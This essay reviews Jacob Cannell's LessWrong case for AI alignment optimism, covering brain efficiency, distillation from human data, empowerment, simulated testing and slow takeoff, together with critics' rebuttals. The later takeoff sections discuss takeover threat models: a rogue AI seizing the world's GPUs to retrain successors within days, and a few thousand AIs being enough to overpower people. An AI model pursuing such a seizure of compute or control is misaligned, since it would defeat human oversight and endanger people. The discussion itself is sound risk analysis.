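# Jacob Cannell's case for optimism about AI alignment: brain efficiency, empowerment and simulated testing

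## Cannell's argument in outline, and why he expects AI to resemble the brain

Jacob Cannell is an engineer who writes about neuroscience and artificial intelligence on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated the dangers of AI. His main concern is alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. In much of his writing, he argues against Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, who expects a superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity by default. Cannell agrees that AI is the dominant risk to humanity, but he puts the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 5 to 10 percent and thinks Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting it are mostly wrong.

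Cannell writes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) that his expertise is almost entirely in neuroscience, deep learning and programming graphics chips (GPUs), the hardware used for most AI. He also runs one of the larger markets for renting GPUs.

The core of Cannell's position dates from 2010, when *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* proposed raising a community of AIs, loosely modelled on the human brain, in a closed virtual world where they would believe themselves human. It also predicted that AIs would overtake people first in speed and then in capacity, with only minor gains in efficiency. He set out the neuroscience in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* in June 2015 and the physics in *Brain Efficiency* in January 2022. He then published two posts on alignment, "LOVE in a simbox is all you need" in September 2022 and "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"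 in October, and two replies to Yudkowsky, three days apart, in April 2023.

One commenter complained that the argument was scattered over all these posts and asked Cannell to bring it together in one place. Assembled, it runs like this:

1. The human brain computes close to the physical limits for conventional hardware.
2. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, will therefore resemble the brain.
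3. Because the brain leaves so little slack, a human-level AI cannot improve itself to something vastly smarter within days or hours, a jump that LessWrong writers call "foom".
4. AI that learns from human data will think in human ways.
5. Agents with almost any long-term goal seek empowerment, meaning influence over their own future, so alignment comes down to choosing whose empowerment the AI seeks.
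6. Developers can test the result by raising AI agents in closed simulations.

Cannell's prediction that AI will resemble the brain depends less on the physics than the order of his argument suggests. He was predicting brain-like AGI in 2015, well before he published his efficiency calculations. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, accepts a version of that prediction in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), though he has no strong opinion on whether the brain is near its physical limits. Cannell's case against foom depends much more on the physics, but he grants that it also depends a lot on how far software can improve.

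The claim about human data would hold even if the brain were inefficient. The empowerment claim doesn't require a brain-like AI, but Cannell's method for building the goal into a machine does, because he bases it on how human instincts attach to learned concepts. Testing an AI in simulation doesn't depend on the other claims, but repeated testing takes time, so this last step implicitly assumes there will be no foom.

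### One learning algorithm or many modules

Cannell rejects evolved modularity, a view of the brain that the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularised. On this view, evolution built the mind out of many special-purpose programs, for tasks such as recognising faces, choosing mates and watching for predators, and learning mostly adjusts those programs. Cannell attributes this view to Yudkowsky. If it were right, copying the brain would be a poor route to AGI, because there would be no central principle to copy.

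Cannell calls the opposite view the "universal learning machine." Such a machine starts with a rough initial bias about which models of the world to try, an initial utility function that determines what counts as reward, and a general learning algorithm. The brain also starts with a coarse wiring plan and a small library of simple inborn circuits, and it learns everything else from experience. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* puts the cultural share of the adult mind at 99.999 percent, though Cannell gives no calculation for the figure.

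His theoretical argument is that the genome is too small to specify every connection in the human brain. Genes can do this in a brain of a thousand neurons or fewer, but the human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and the genome has not grown to match. It must therefore describe whole modules and fill them by repeating a simple pattern. The primary visual cortex contains about 200 million neurons, and Cannell sees no reason to think it needs more genetic instruction than any other module.

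The most direct evidence comes from brain areas that take over another sense. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues reported rerouting the nerves from ferrets' eyes into the auditory cortex, which then developed the edge-detecting features typical of visual cortex. It came to work as visual cortex, though less well than normal visual cortex does. Vuillerme and colleagues showed in 2009 that people can learn to use sensory signals delivered to the tongue, and a later device gives blind people crude vision that way. In 2011 Thaler and colleagues scanned the brains of blind people who navigate by clicking and listening for the echoes, and found that these people processed the echoes mainly in cortex that would normally handle sight.

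Cannell calls this decisive, at least for the cortex. A commenter under the 2015 post disagreed, arguing that the same regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, that damage to one region can cause something as specific as face blindness, and that many newborn mammals show complex behaviour straight away. Cannell replied that damage to a brain region also destroys what that region has learned, so either theory predicts such specific losses. On newborn mammals, he replied that small, short-lived animals have less to gain from learning. Rabbits move fairly well without a cortex, while larger primates depend on theirs almost completely.

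The rewiring results seem to rule out a cortex full of fixed circuits for seeing and hearing, but they have no bearing on the older parts of the brain. Byrnes considers the universal learning machine a good starting point for understanding the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and evolved modularity a good one for the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his account, those older regions calculate most of the brain's reward signal, so they largely determine what a person wants. Cannell thinks the inborn drives are fewer and simpler than Byrnes does, but he accepted Byrnes's estimate that a full description of them would take thousands of lines of code.

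Artificial networks are a second line of evidence. When researchers train image networks on natural scenes, the early layers learn much the same edge filters as the primary visual cortex. This happens so reliably that, according to *Brain Efficiency*, the absence of these filters often indicates a bug in the code. Networks with more brain-like constraints also develop two separate processing streams and areas that specialise in particular categories, as the brain does.

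Byrnes notes, however, that AI took adjustable connection weights and distributed representations from neuroscience, so it is hard to treat that part of the resemblance as an independent discovery. He gives more weight to ideas that AI researchers developed first and only later recognised in the brain. One arguable example is temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from the gap between successive predictions of reward.

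By 2023 Cannell was relying most on scaling, the finding that networks become more capable as developers use more computation to train them. He describes the human brain as a primate brain with a few adjustments, about three times bigger and with a childhood about three times longer, which gives it roughly ten times the total training. In his account, that was enough to produce language. If a simple learner with a lot of computation can become intelligent, then enlarging a simple artificial network should also produce intelligence, and he regards OpenAI's GPT models as a successful test of this idea.

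The prediction was good, and it is strong evidence against the view that intelligence needs hundreds of purpose-built parts. But it shows that one simple recipe works without ruling out others. When a commenter asked whether an undiscovered algorithm might be more efficient, Cannell agreed that it might, and said he doubted that transformers, the architecture behind GPT, were the final design. He argued, however, that the odds of finding a more efficient algorithm shrink as researchers search more of the possibilities, and that similar learners evolved in several unrelated lineages.

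### From an efficient brain to a brain-like machine

*Brain Efficiency* adds an argument from engineering. Cannell reasons that if the brain is near the physical limits, then efficient intelligence looks like a brain, and competition will push AI towards the same design. Moving data uses much of the energy in a large computer. A synapse both stores the strength of a connection and computes with it, whereas a GPU has to fetch that number from memory first. Cannell expects AI to move eventually to neuromorphic hardware, chips that store and process information in the same place, and its learning methods to change to suit them.

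Byrnes does not see why this follows, since a wildly different algorithm might approach the same limits. A commenter under *Brain Efficiency* gave the example of an image-processing method that needs far fewer operations overall but has to perform a thousand of them in sequence. A computer could run it easily, but evolution could not have used it, because each step in the brain takes around ten milliseconds and an animal can't wait ten seconds to see a predator.

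Cannell answered that serial computation scales badly, because a bigger machine spends ever more time and energy reaching distant memory. This is a fair point about most of the computation, but it is much weaker against a mixed design the commenter also suggested, which pairs a large parallel processor with a small, fast serial one. When another reader objected that several very efficient architectures might exist, Cannell agreed. He still thought that the range of brain-like designs was wide and that AI would probably converge on it, but said it was harder to show that no other kind of design would work.

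The most damaging exchange was about the word "brain-like". A commenter imagined someone in 1900 who looks at birds and balloons, correctly concludes that future flying machines will have wings, and calls them "birdomorphic". The commenter said that calling a computer brain-like because it keeps memory next to processing is like calling a fighter jet a kind of sparrow. Cannell replied that by "brain-like" he had mostly meant neuromorphic, which made his statement almost a tautology. The answer was that the statement then carries almost no information.

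*Brain Efficiency* infers that AGI will need something like a human upbringing, and that psychology may help AI safety more than abstract philosophy does. Neither conclusion follows from where a machine keeps its memory, because a machine could share the brain's physical layout without sharing its psychology.

*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a Center on Long-Term Risk essay on when to expect advanced AI, argues that evolution produces intricate, efficient designs "even when simple inefficient designs work just fine for human purposes". Cannell says he generally agrees with the essay. He also expects the first AGIs to run on GPUs and to be only somewhat brain-like, with the closer resemblance coming later. The pressure towards efficiency therefore mostly shapes mature technology, and offers less reassurance about the first systems that anyone has to align.

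### Human text and the space of possible minds

Cannell has another reason to expect human-like AI that doesn't depend on hardware. Yudkowsky has long argued that the space of possible minds is enormous and that human minds occupy a tiny part of it. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes his line that two AI designs might be less similar to each other than "you are to a ...". If building an AI amounts to drawing a mind from that space more or less at random, the chance of getting one with anything like human values is tiny.

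Cannell's reply is that nobody draws at random. He points to distillation, a standard technique in which engineers train one neural network on the recorded inputs and outputs of another until it behaves like the original. They need no access to the original's internal workings. Internet text, he argues, is a vast record of the inputs and outputs of human brains, so a language model trained on it is a partial copy of human minds. The width of the space then stops mattering. As evidence he listed human-like quirks in the models of 2023, which responded to flattery and priming and were bad at multiplying large numbers. (The last of these has dated, since later models are far better at arithmetic.)

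Commenters under the same post objected that similar output does not necessarily imply similar thinking. A model could learn to predict text by reconstructing the thoughts behind it, but there may be other ways, and a system can reproduce human mistakes without making them for human reasons. Cannell answered that enough data fills in the gaps, much as a small fraction of an image's pixels can be enough to recover the whole picture.

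One commenter proposed a better test, looking at cases where a model fails at what its training rewarded. When language models were asked to predict the output of a Python interpreter, they tended to make the mistakes a careless person would, even though the training examples came mostly from real machines. This is modest evidence for Cannell. As evidence against him, the same commenter cited odd strings of text that triggered responses unlike any human error, though such failures were rare in ordinary use.

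Another objection, which has grown stronger since 2023, is that developers don't have to keep training on human data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, and a commenter predicted that language models would likewise learn from machine-generated problems, including ones that people can't solve, and become less like human minds in the process. Developers now do a good deal of this kind of training, rewarding models for correct answers in mathematics and programming. Distillation still describes how a language model's training begins, but it accounts for less of the finished model than it used to.

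Even an AI that faithfully copied human thinking would not necessarily share human goals. One commenter observed that being able to explain human values doesn't commit a model to acting on them. Cannell claims less here than his tone suggests. He says distillation defeats the argument that AI will be misaligned by default, but does not by itself show that AI will be aligned.

### The same algorithm with different goals

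Byrnes makes the sharpest version of this point by separating a learning algorithm from the trained model it produces. He largely agrees with Cannell about the algorithm, and expects AGI to come from researchers on broadly brain-like paths, but he is closer to Yudkowsky about the trained model. He says one brain-like algorithm, run with a thousand different reward functions, can produce a thousand models with wildly different desires and ideas of what is right. The models might behave alike for a while, because agents with different final goals tend to seek the same resources along the way. He also expects people to choose, by default, reward functions unlike those of any human or animal, such as a reward for making paperclips.

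This objection is hard to answer because one can accept nearly everything Cannell says about the brain and still raise it. It also fits Cannell's definition of a universal learning machine, in which the designer has to supply the utility function separately. In the 2015 post, Cannell says that training data is all that matters in the end, but concedes a few paragraphs later that giving such a machine the right values would still need a solution, and suggests looking for one in the way people acquire their values.

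## Is the brain close to the physical limits of computation?

In December 2021 Yudkowsky wrote in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature, but he doesn't show how he arrived at that figure. He argues there that nobody can use estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when AGI will arrive. He also argues that AGI could need far less computation than a brain uses, partly because biology is wasteful. For example, a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of its fibres before it can fire again. He contrasts this with ATP synthase, an enzyme that may be close to 100 percent efficient but is more than 1.5 billion years old.

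Cannell puts the brain within about a factor of ten of the limit, and in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* he treats Yudkowsky's figure as a plain error. But they use different limits. Yudkowsky compares the brain with the least energy that any computer could use at the brain's temperature, while Cannell compares it with the least that a conventional computer of the brain's size could use. A conventional computer here means an irreversible one, which erases information as it works and gives off heat each time it does.

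### Cannell's estimate

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Erasure turns two possible states into one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states can't shrink, so the surroundings must gain disorder, in the form of heat. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 electronvolts (eV). An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt.

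Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that a useful computer needs much more energy per bit than the Landauer limit. A device stores a bit behind an energy barrier, and random thermal motion sometimes carries the bit over it. For a barrier of energy E, the chance of an error is roughly exp(−E/kT), which is 46 percent at 0.02 eV, 2 percent at 0.1 eV and about 10⁻¹⁷ at 1 eV. Cannell therefore takes 1 eV, more than fifty times the Landauer limit, as the energy needed for a reliable bit, and 0.1 eV for an unreliable one.

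(In a footnote he gives the error rate at 1 eV as 10⁻²⁵, which doesn't fit the formula. He concludes that a chip with ten billion single-electron transistors, running at a billion cycles a second, would make about two errors a month. The formula gives around a hundred errors a second. Getting down to 10⁻²⁵ would take about 1.5 eV, so the slip makes little difference to his argument.)

Cannell next estimates the energy used by interconnect, the wiring that carries signals within a chip or, in a brain, the axons and dendrites. He treats a wire as a row of tiles about 1 nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron at 1 eV. Passing a bit from one tile to the next uses one bit's worth of energy, which he takes to be 1 eV. That works out to 160 femtojoules (fJ) per bit per millimetre, which he rounds to 100. He thinks weaker signals and a lot of error correction could reduce it to about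 10. Real chip wires use tens to hundreds of fJ per bit per millimetre, and Cannell considers this close match strong evidence for the model.

The brain has about a million kilometres of wiring. If all of it carries 10 bits a second at 1 eV per bit per nanometre, it needs 1.6 watts, or 1 watt with Cannell's rounding.

Synapses need less power. The brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ of them, each active about once every two seconds, which makes 10¹⁴ operations a second. Cannell treats each operation as a multiplication of the incoming signal by the strength of the connection. A synapse represents these quantities by the number of charged particles that cross its membrane. A count of N particles varies randomly by about √N, so distinguishing 256 levels (8 bits) takes about 256², or 65,000 particles. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000, which is also about how many ions researchers estimate cross in a typical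 transmission. At 0.1 eV per particle, all the synapses together need about 0.16 watts.

The total is a little under 2 watts, and Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts. On these assumptions, the brain uses about six times the minimum power.

The synapse figure depends heavily on the assumed precision. Measurements in the hippocampus suggest about 5 bits, which would take only about 1,000 particles. If every synapse worked at that precision, the synapse total would fall below 2 milliwatts. Cannell argues in defence of his figure that synapses vary and the most precise ones dominate the average, and that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn well. At either precision, most of his minimum comes from the wiring.

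### The cost of a reliable bit

LessWrong user DaemonicSigil replied to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* on the day it appeared, in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). DaemonicSigil agreed that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but denied that erasing the bit has to turn all of that energy into heat. In principle, a machine can recover most of the energy and lose only kT ln 2, however reliable the bit is. Cannell took his formula from a section of a paper by the reversible computing researcher Michael Frank. In that section, Frank assumes for the moment that the machine loses all the energy, and in the next he explains that it can recover part of it.

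Cannell replied that every conventional computer does lose all of it, and that other engineers also arrive at figures near 1 eV. DaemonicSigil accepted this for current technology. They still disagreed about what is possible in principle, because Cannell maintained that kT ln 2 applies only to an erasure that takes infinitely long or fails half the time. He is right that faster erasure takes more energy. But an erasure that fails half the time leaves the bit random, so it hasn't erased anything, and kT ln 2 can't be the energy it requires. DaemonicSigil seems to be right about the physics, though Cannell seems to be right about the chips that companies make.

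The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that computation can be reversible, so a computer doesn't have to erase bits. A reversible computer can be built from components such as the Fredkin gate, whose three inputs can be worked out from its three outputs. Cannell accepts this but doubts that such machines will be practical any time soon, because they need more space and accumulate errors, and correcting the errors means erasing bits.

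One commenter objected that "near thermodynamic efficiency limits" was shorthand for a much weaker claim, that nobody can do far better than the brain unless reversible computing becomes practical. Cannell said this was fair and that he should be more careful to say "limits for conventional computation".

### The cost of moving a bit

Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving information. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a full hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell grants that light and superconducting wires can carry signals with almost no loss. But he considers light too bulky for short connections, since its wavelength is about a thousand times that of the electrons in his model, and he considers superconductors impractical for the foreseeable future. That leaves ordinary wires, the part of his model that critics disputed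 most.

spxtr, a physicist who works in nanoelectronics, rejected the tiles altogether. Signals don't travel by hopping from one electron to the next. A voltage applied at one end sets up electric and magnetic fields along the wire, while the electrons themselves barely move. How much energy this wastes depends on the wire's thickness and material, on its surroundings and on the voltage, and engineers can change it by orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Nothing about 1 nanometre makes it the natural unit.

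Data from an ordinary passive copper cable discussed in the exchange supports this. The cable carries 40 gigabits a second over 5 metres on less than 1 watt. That is under 5 fJ per bit per millimetre, less than a twentieth of Cannell's main figure and less than half of his lowest. spxtr noted that the true loss could be even smaller, because the manufacturer lists the same "less than 1 watt" for every length.

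spxtr also calculated the losses in a 100-metre coaxial cable, the thick shielded kind. With 1 watt of signal going in at 5 gigahertz, about nine-tenths turns to heat along the way. Even so, Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel allows about 160 gigabits a second to get through. The loss comes to roughly 0.05 fJ per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times below the bottom of Cannell's range. This is a theoretical capacity, and real equipment would do worse, but Cannell was claiming a theoretical minimum.

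Cannell answers that such cables are efficient because they are thick, and that nothing that thick would fit between the parts of a chip or a brain. This is a reasonable point about design, but it implies that the loss per nanometre is not a limit on wires in general. By his own figures, some of the brain's wiring also loses less energy than the low end of his range. He puts the loss in axons with an insulating myelin sheath at about 5 fJ per bit per millimetre.

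Byrnes, who has a physics doctorate, offers an explanation in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) for why Cannell's model matches real chips so well. A wire and the metal around it act as a capacitor, which stores charge. Each time the signal changes, the chip has to charge or discharge that capacitor, and the energy lost rises with the square of the voltage. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, so chips use the same voltage on their wires. The wire alone would need only about 0.7 millivolts for its signal to stand out clearly from the noise. Chips therefore use about 700 times the voltage the wire needs and lose about 500,000 times as much energy.

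Byrnes's formula also gives a loss close to Cannell's for present chips. He considers this a coincidence, but a less surprising one than it looks, because both formulas combine similar physical quantities. In Byrnes's model, unlike Cannell's, the loss can fall. He thinks it could in principle drop about a million-fold if engineers put a tiny voltage converter in front of each transistor, or replaced transistors with switches that work at around a millivolt. Some of these devices exist as laboratory prototypes, but he isn't "particularly holding [his] breath" for them to reach commercial chips.

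A commenter under the same post went back to the engineering papers behind the tile model. The papers use tiles to estimate the energy needed to copy one switch's output to several nearby switches in a chip packed as densely as possible. For longer wires, they use the same capacitor formula as Byrnes.

Cannell replied to Byrnes that he regretted using the word "fundamental". He had meant that conventional wires are close to Pareto-efficient, so a designer can't cut their energy use without giving up something else, such as compactness or speed. He still thinks it is significant that biology and the chip industry ended up with similar trade-offs despite using very different materials. That similarity is some evidence for a practical barrier, but Byrnes can explain the chip industry's trade-offs by the voltage that transistors need.

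### How much work does a synapse do?

Yudkowsky commented in April 2023 on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a post by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel that offered money for reviews of Cannell's calculations. He pointed out that sending a single spike across a synapse takes about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, which the cell then has to take back up. The cell also has to pump out thousands of ions that flow in through the membrane. Each of these steps is irreversible, so he couldn't see how the brain could be within even a factor of a thousand of the limit.

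Cannell answered that a synapse does much more than pass on a single bit. It stores the connection's strength, multiplies the incoming signal by that strength, boosts the result and adjusts the strength as the brain learns. Yudkowsky replied that none of this explained a "10,000-fold redundancy" of ions and neurotransmitters.

Cannell explains the numbers by arguing that a synapse that represents a quantity by counting particles needs many particles to be precise. This assumes that the quantity has to be a count of particles. DaemonicSigil observed that a digital machine can multiply two 8-bit numbers by manipulating 16 bits, and that erasing 16 bits takes at most 0.32 eV. Cannell's analogue multiplication takes about 6,000 eV.

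Cannell called this comparison nonsense because the many switches and wires in a real digital multiplier also use energy. He is right about conventional multipliers, which erase intermediate results at every stage. Getting near 0.32 eV would require reversible logic inside the multiplier and wiring that uses almost no energy.

Different assumptions account for almost the whole dispute, as the following figures show. All of them use Cannell's 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second and 10 watts for the brain.

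| Assumptions | Minimum power | Brain's use compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Wires at 1 eV per nanometre, 8-bit analogue synapses | 1.8 watts | about 6 times |
| Wires at 0.1 eV per nanometre, 8-bit analogue synapses | 0.3 watts | about 30 times |
| Free wiring, 8-bit analogue synapses | 0.16 watts | about 60 times |
| Free wiring, digital multiplication at 0.32 eV | 5 millionths of a watt | about 2 million times |

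Yudkowsky's half a million is therefore a plausible figure for the brain's distance from the thermodynamic limit, even though he didn't derive it this way. Cannell doubts that Yudkowsky had reversible computers in mind, since Yudkowsky blamed the inefficiency on the pumping of ions along axons. But if signals can in principle travel with almost no energy, that pumping counts as waste. Cannell's factor of ten is plausible for machines that compute in roughly the way a brain does, but it does not show that physics forbids much more efficient ones.

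### Size and cooling

A smaller brain would have shorter wires and so use less energy. Cannell estimates that the brain is probably ten times wider than its parts require, and he explains the extra size partly by the need to lose heat. He applies the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which relates a surface's temperature to the heat it radiates. If 10 watts leave through 0.01 square metres, an uncooled surface would reach around 90 °C, and a brain a tenth as wide would reach about 900 °C. (The area is too small. A sphere with the brain's volume has nearly five times as much surface.)

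Readers of *Brain Efficiency* objected that radiation plays almost no part in how brains or chips lose heat. Blood carries heat away from the brain, and metal and moving air carry it away from a chip. Cannell replied that he had only wanted to give an idea of the temperature without active cooling, that the brain's heat was "not a serious cooling challenge", and that the important quantity was heat per unit of surface. When another reader pointed out that a coolant can carry heat from a small computer to a large radiator, Cannell agreed that the human body already does this to some extent, and guessed that it gained perhaps a factor of ten.

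Cannell defended a narrower version of the argument against a commenter who thought that shrinking the brain might have no drawbacks. He replied that halving the brain's width would at best halve the heat from its wires, but would cut the heat that a given coolant can remove to a quarter. This may well help explain the size of the brain, which is cooled by warm blood. It constrains machines less, because their designers can use colder liquid and pump it faster.

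### The prize and what it settled

Gietelink Oldenziel was impressed by Cannell's analysis and puzzled that so few people discussed it, but couldn't judge it himself. He said in advance that he would reward serious technical engagement from either side and would not decide who was right. Over a hundred comments followed. He named four winners in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* in July 2023, and each received $150. Cannell contributed part of the prize money.

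DaemonicSigil won for another post on the time and energy needed to erase a bit, and spxtr for the coaxial cable calculation. Byrnes won for his patient explanations of how wires work. The fourth winner, Ege Erdil, had pressed both sides to say exactly where they disagreed and had suggested looking for a cable that broke Cannell's limit, though he doubted that any did.

The judge had once given a talk presenting Cannell's view, but the contest left him "much more skeptical". He hadn't realised how far Cannell's account differed from established physics, and he concluded that the tile model was probably invalid. He still thought many of Cannell's points about trade-offs in brain and computer design were sensible. He described himself as a layman, so his change of mind is weaker evidence than the cable calculations, which anyone can check.

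The two sides never reconciled their models. Byrnes still could not make sense of the tiles when he left the discussion, and spxtr gave up after calling them a crackpot theory. The two sides also did not agree on how little energy a conventional wire could use if it had to be as thin as the brain's.

A commenter on the *Award Ceremony* post raised a problem that better wire physics wouldn't solve. Cannell had checked his estimate against a GPU from 2021, which by his count performed about as many operations a second as a brain but used 300 watts instead of 10. The commenter argued that the two kinds of operation aren't comparable, because a chip that can do a million operations a second takes in a million pairs of numbers and returns a million sums or products, while synaptic operations have no such measurable output. Even if every synapse were as efficient as possible, the brain could still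 use far more synaptic operations on a task than the task requires.

Recent work on energy use doesn't settle this problem because it compares the brain with existing machines. The brain could be far more efficient than today's chips and still be a very long way from the physical limit. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, write that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than modern AI systems use. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, look to biology because AI facilities are using more and more electricity and water. Both papers fit Cannell's view that hardware designers have a lot to learn from the brain.

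## From an efficient brain to a slow takeoff

Cannell cares about the brain's efficiency because of its implications for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it. In January 2022 he explained the link using Moore's law, the long-running trend of chipmakers fitting ever more transistors on a chip. If the brain is six orders of magnitude less efficient than practical hardware could be, engineers would still have all of that improvement to make after machines matched the brain. At the pace of early 2022, this might take two decades, but AIs that designed their own chips could do it much faster. If the brain is already close to the limit, a self-improving AI that matched it would have little efficiency left to gain.

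This assumes that a machine must be as efficient as the brain to match its abilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who wrote *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, objected that AGI is software that does intellectual work as well as a person does, whatever it costs to run. Cannell's own forecast supports the objection. He expects the first AGIs to use about 100 times as much energy per agent as a brain does, and hardware improvements after AGI arrives to close that gap.

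### A thousand copies at human speed

Cannell argues that memory prevents an artificial brain from thinking a million times faster than a person, even though computer chips switch about a million times faster than neurons fire. A brain-sized network has at least 100 trillion connections, and storing their strengths takes roughly 100 terabytes. A high-end GPU of the early 2020s held about 100 gigabytes, so it would take about 1,000 GPUs just to hold one such network.

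The GPUs also have to fetch all those strengths from memory again at each step of thought. By Cannell's figures, a GPU can do about a thousand calculations in the time it takes to fetch one number. If it ran a single mind, it would spend nearly all its time waiting for memory. The GPU is used much more efficiently if it fetches each number once and applies it to a thousand copies of the network, each thinking about something different. A thousand GPUs therefore run about a thousand copies at roughly human speed, and a million GPUs would run a million copies at the same speed.

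Neuromorphic chips store each connection's strength where they use it, so they would avoid the wait for data from memory, but they need more power to run faster. Cannell estimates that a brain-sized chip would use 10 watts at the brain's top speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. Ten megawatts would produce far too much heat for a skull, but a large data centre can supply that much power, so these estimates don't rule out thought at that speed.

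The thousand copies could pool what they learn, which would be their one great advantage over people. Cannell estimated in 2022 that they could gather a human lifetime of experience in about a month, for about $1 million, if someone worked out what is still unknown about the brain.

This argument assumes that AGI needs a network the size of a brain. Commercial language models already write more than ten tokens (words or parts of words) a second, Cannell's figure for the speed of human thought, partly because they are much smaller than a brain. Byrnes guessed in June 2025 that a single gaming GPU could run a human-level AGI at human speed, and even train it. A commenter replied with roughly the same count of synapses and bytes as Cannell's. Nobody yet knows whether a machine needs to store a number for every synapse.

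### Retraining on every chip in the world

In his second reply to Yudkowsky, in April 2023, Cannell went through the ways an AI could "foom", or become orders of magnitude more intelligent within days. He treats an AI's intelligence as the product of its intelligence per operation, its operations per joule, and the joules it has. The same formula works with dollars in place of joules, and whichever gives the lower result sets the limit. Foom requires an enormous increase in at least one of these quantities.

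New chips take months or years to design and make. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to get around this with nanotechnology, tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule, but Cannell thinks living cells are already about as good as such machines can be. If so, an AI that needed more computing power quickly would have to take over existing chips.

Cannell counted fewer than a million high-end GPUs in the world in 2023, which together could do roughly 10²⁶ operations a day. He estimated that training a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and assumed that each further generation takes about ten times as many as the last. At the top of that range, an AI that seized all those GPUs would need about 12 days to train its first successor. At the bottom, it could train two generations in little more than a day and a third within two weeks. Cannell adds that these times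 hold only if chips scattered around the world can train one network together efficiently; otherwise each cycle would take 10 to 100 times longer.

The lower estimate is uncomfortably close to foom, and companies have bought many more chips since 2023. Ten times the computing power would cut the 12 days to just over one. Cannell answers that people will have those chips too, along with helpful AIs, so a rogue AI would need to be more capable to overpower them. A commenter pointed out that this is an assumption about how civilisation works. It seems plausible if many groups have similar AIs, but less so if one company is well ahead.

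### More power and more copies

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, did not see why the brain's efficiency should limit an AI that can build a brain the size of a factory. Another commenter, Vaniver, noted that birds fly a long way on few calories, but a plane burning cheap fuel can get from New York to London much sooner. Likewise, a brain may use 10 watts very efficiently and still be less capable than a machine that uses a million.

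Cannell replied to Habryka that the first superintelligence would already fill a factory. He told another commenter that if an AI needed 10 GPUs and 10 kilowatts to rival one person, an AI with the power of 10 billion people would need 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts, many times what the world generates. This is a good argument against the idea that an AI could quickly outgrow all of humanity by adding hardware. Kokotajlo answered that people would have lost control long before an AI reached that scale. He noted that SpaceX's staff use about as much energy as the same number of high-school students, though the two groups are not equally capable.

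Byrnes made the economic version of this objection in 2023. He argued that even an AGI using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage, and that the world would run out of GPUs long before it ran out of power. Cannell largely agreed, except about robots, which have to carry their power supply with them.

Data centre electricity use shows how loose the energy limit is. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). That is an average of 55 gigawatts. At Cannell's 1 kilowatt per agent, that much power would run about 55 million human-level agents if data centres did nothing else. They do a lot of other work, and most of their machines aren't suitable, but even one percent of that power would run more than half a million agents, which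 could work around the clock.

Byrnes thinks a takeover might need far fewer. He first took Cannell to be saying that the GPUs made in 2021 were equivalent to about 5 million brains, then cut this to perhaps 5,000 to allow for memory. He still considered 5,000 enough, since Hitler and Stalin had one brain each. The comparison shows that a takeover need not depend on having more brainpower than everyone else, but it doesn't show that 5,000 AIs would succeed, because both men also had millions of human followers.

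### Software and the human precedent

These hardware limits don't apply to software, where Cannell says most of the uncertainty about sudden gains lies. He thinks a vastly better algorithm is unlikely because evolution and AI researchers have already searched so widely. Programmers also exhausted the potential of each new games console within a few years, and he doubts anyone will ever get a modern game engine to run on a 1970s Atari.

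Yudkowsky's example of a software leap is AlphaZero, which surpassed everything people had learned about Go in about a day. Cannell replied that the program used 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than any person could. He also argued that a small, fast network can master Go because the game is simple, while in the real world ever larger networks do better. Byrnes expects more from fast serial computation. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, he suggests imagining what a person can do with a pocket calculator, and then thinking "much bigger than that".

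One commenter asked why software couldn't keep improving in whatever way sets Einstein apart from the average person, since their brains use about the same amount of computation. Cannell attributes exceptional ability partly to talent and partly to an early start and years of focused work. He also thinks human ability levels off, and doubts that John von Neumann was ten times better than Einstein. But all people have nearly the same brain design, so a limit on human ability is weak evidence of a limit for machines.

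Humans left other animals far behind, even though those animals presumably have efficient brains too. A commenter objected that Cannell's argument would have ruled this out as well. Cannell replies that foom has already happened, and "it was us". He says the great change was language, which let people pass on what they had learned instead of losing it when they died. He thinks this could happen only once, because language already lets people describe any procedure a computer can carry out, and nothing is more general than that.

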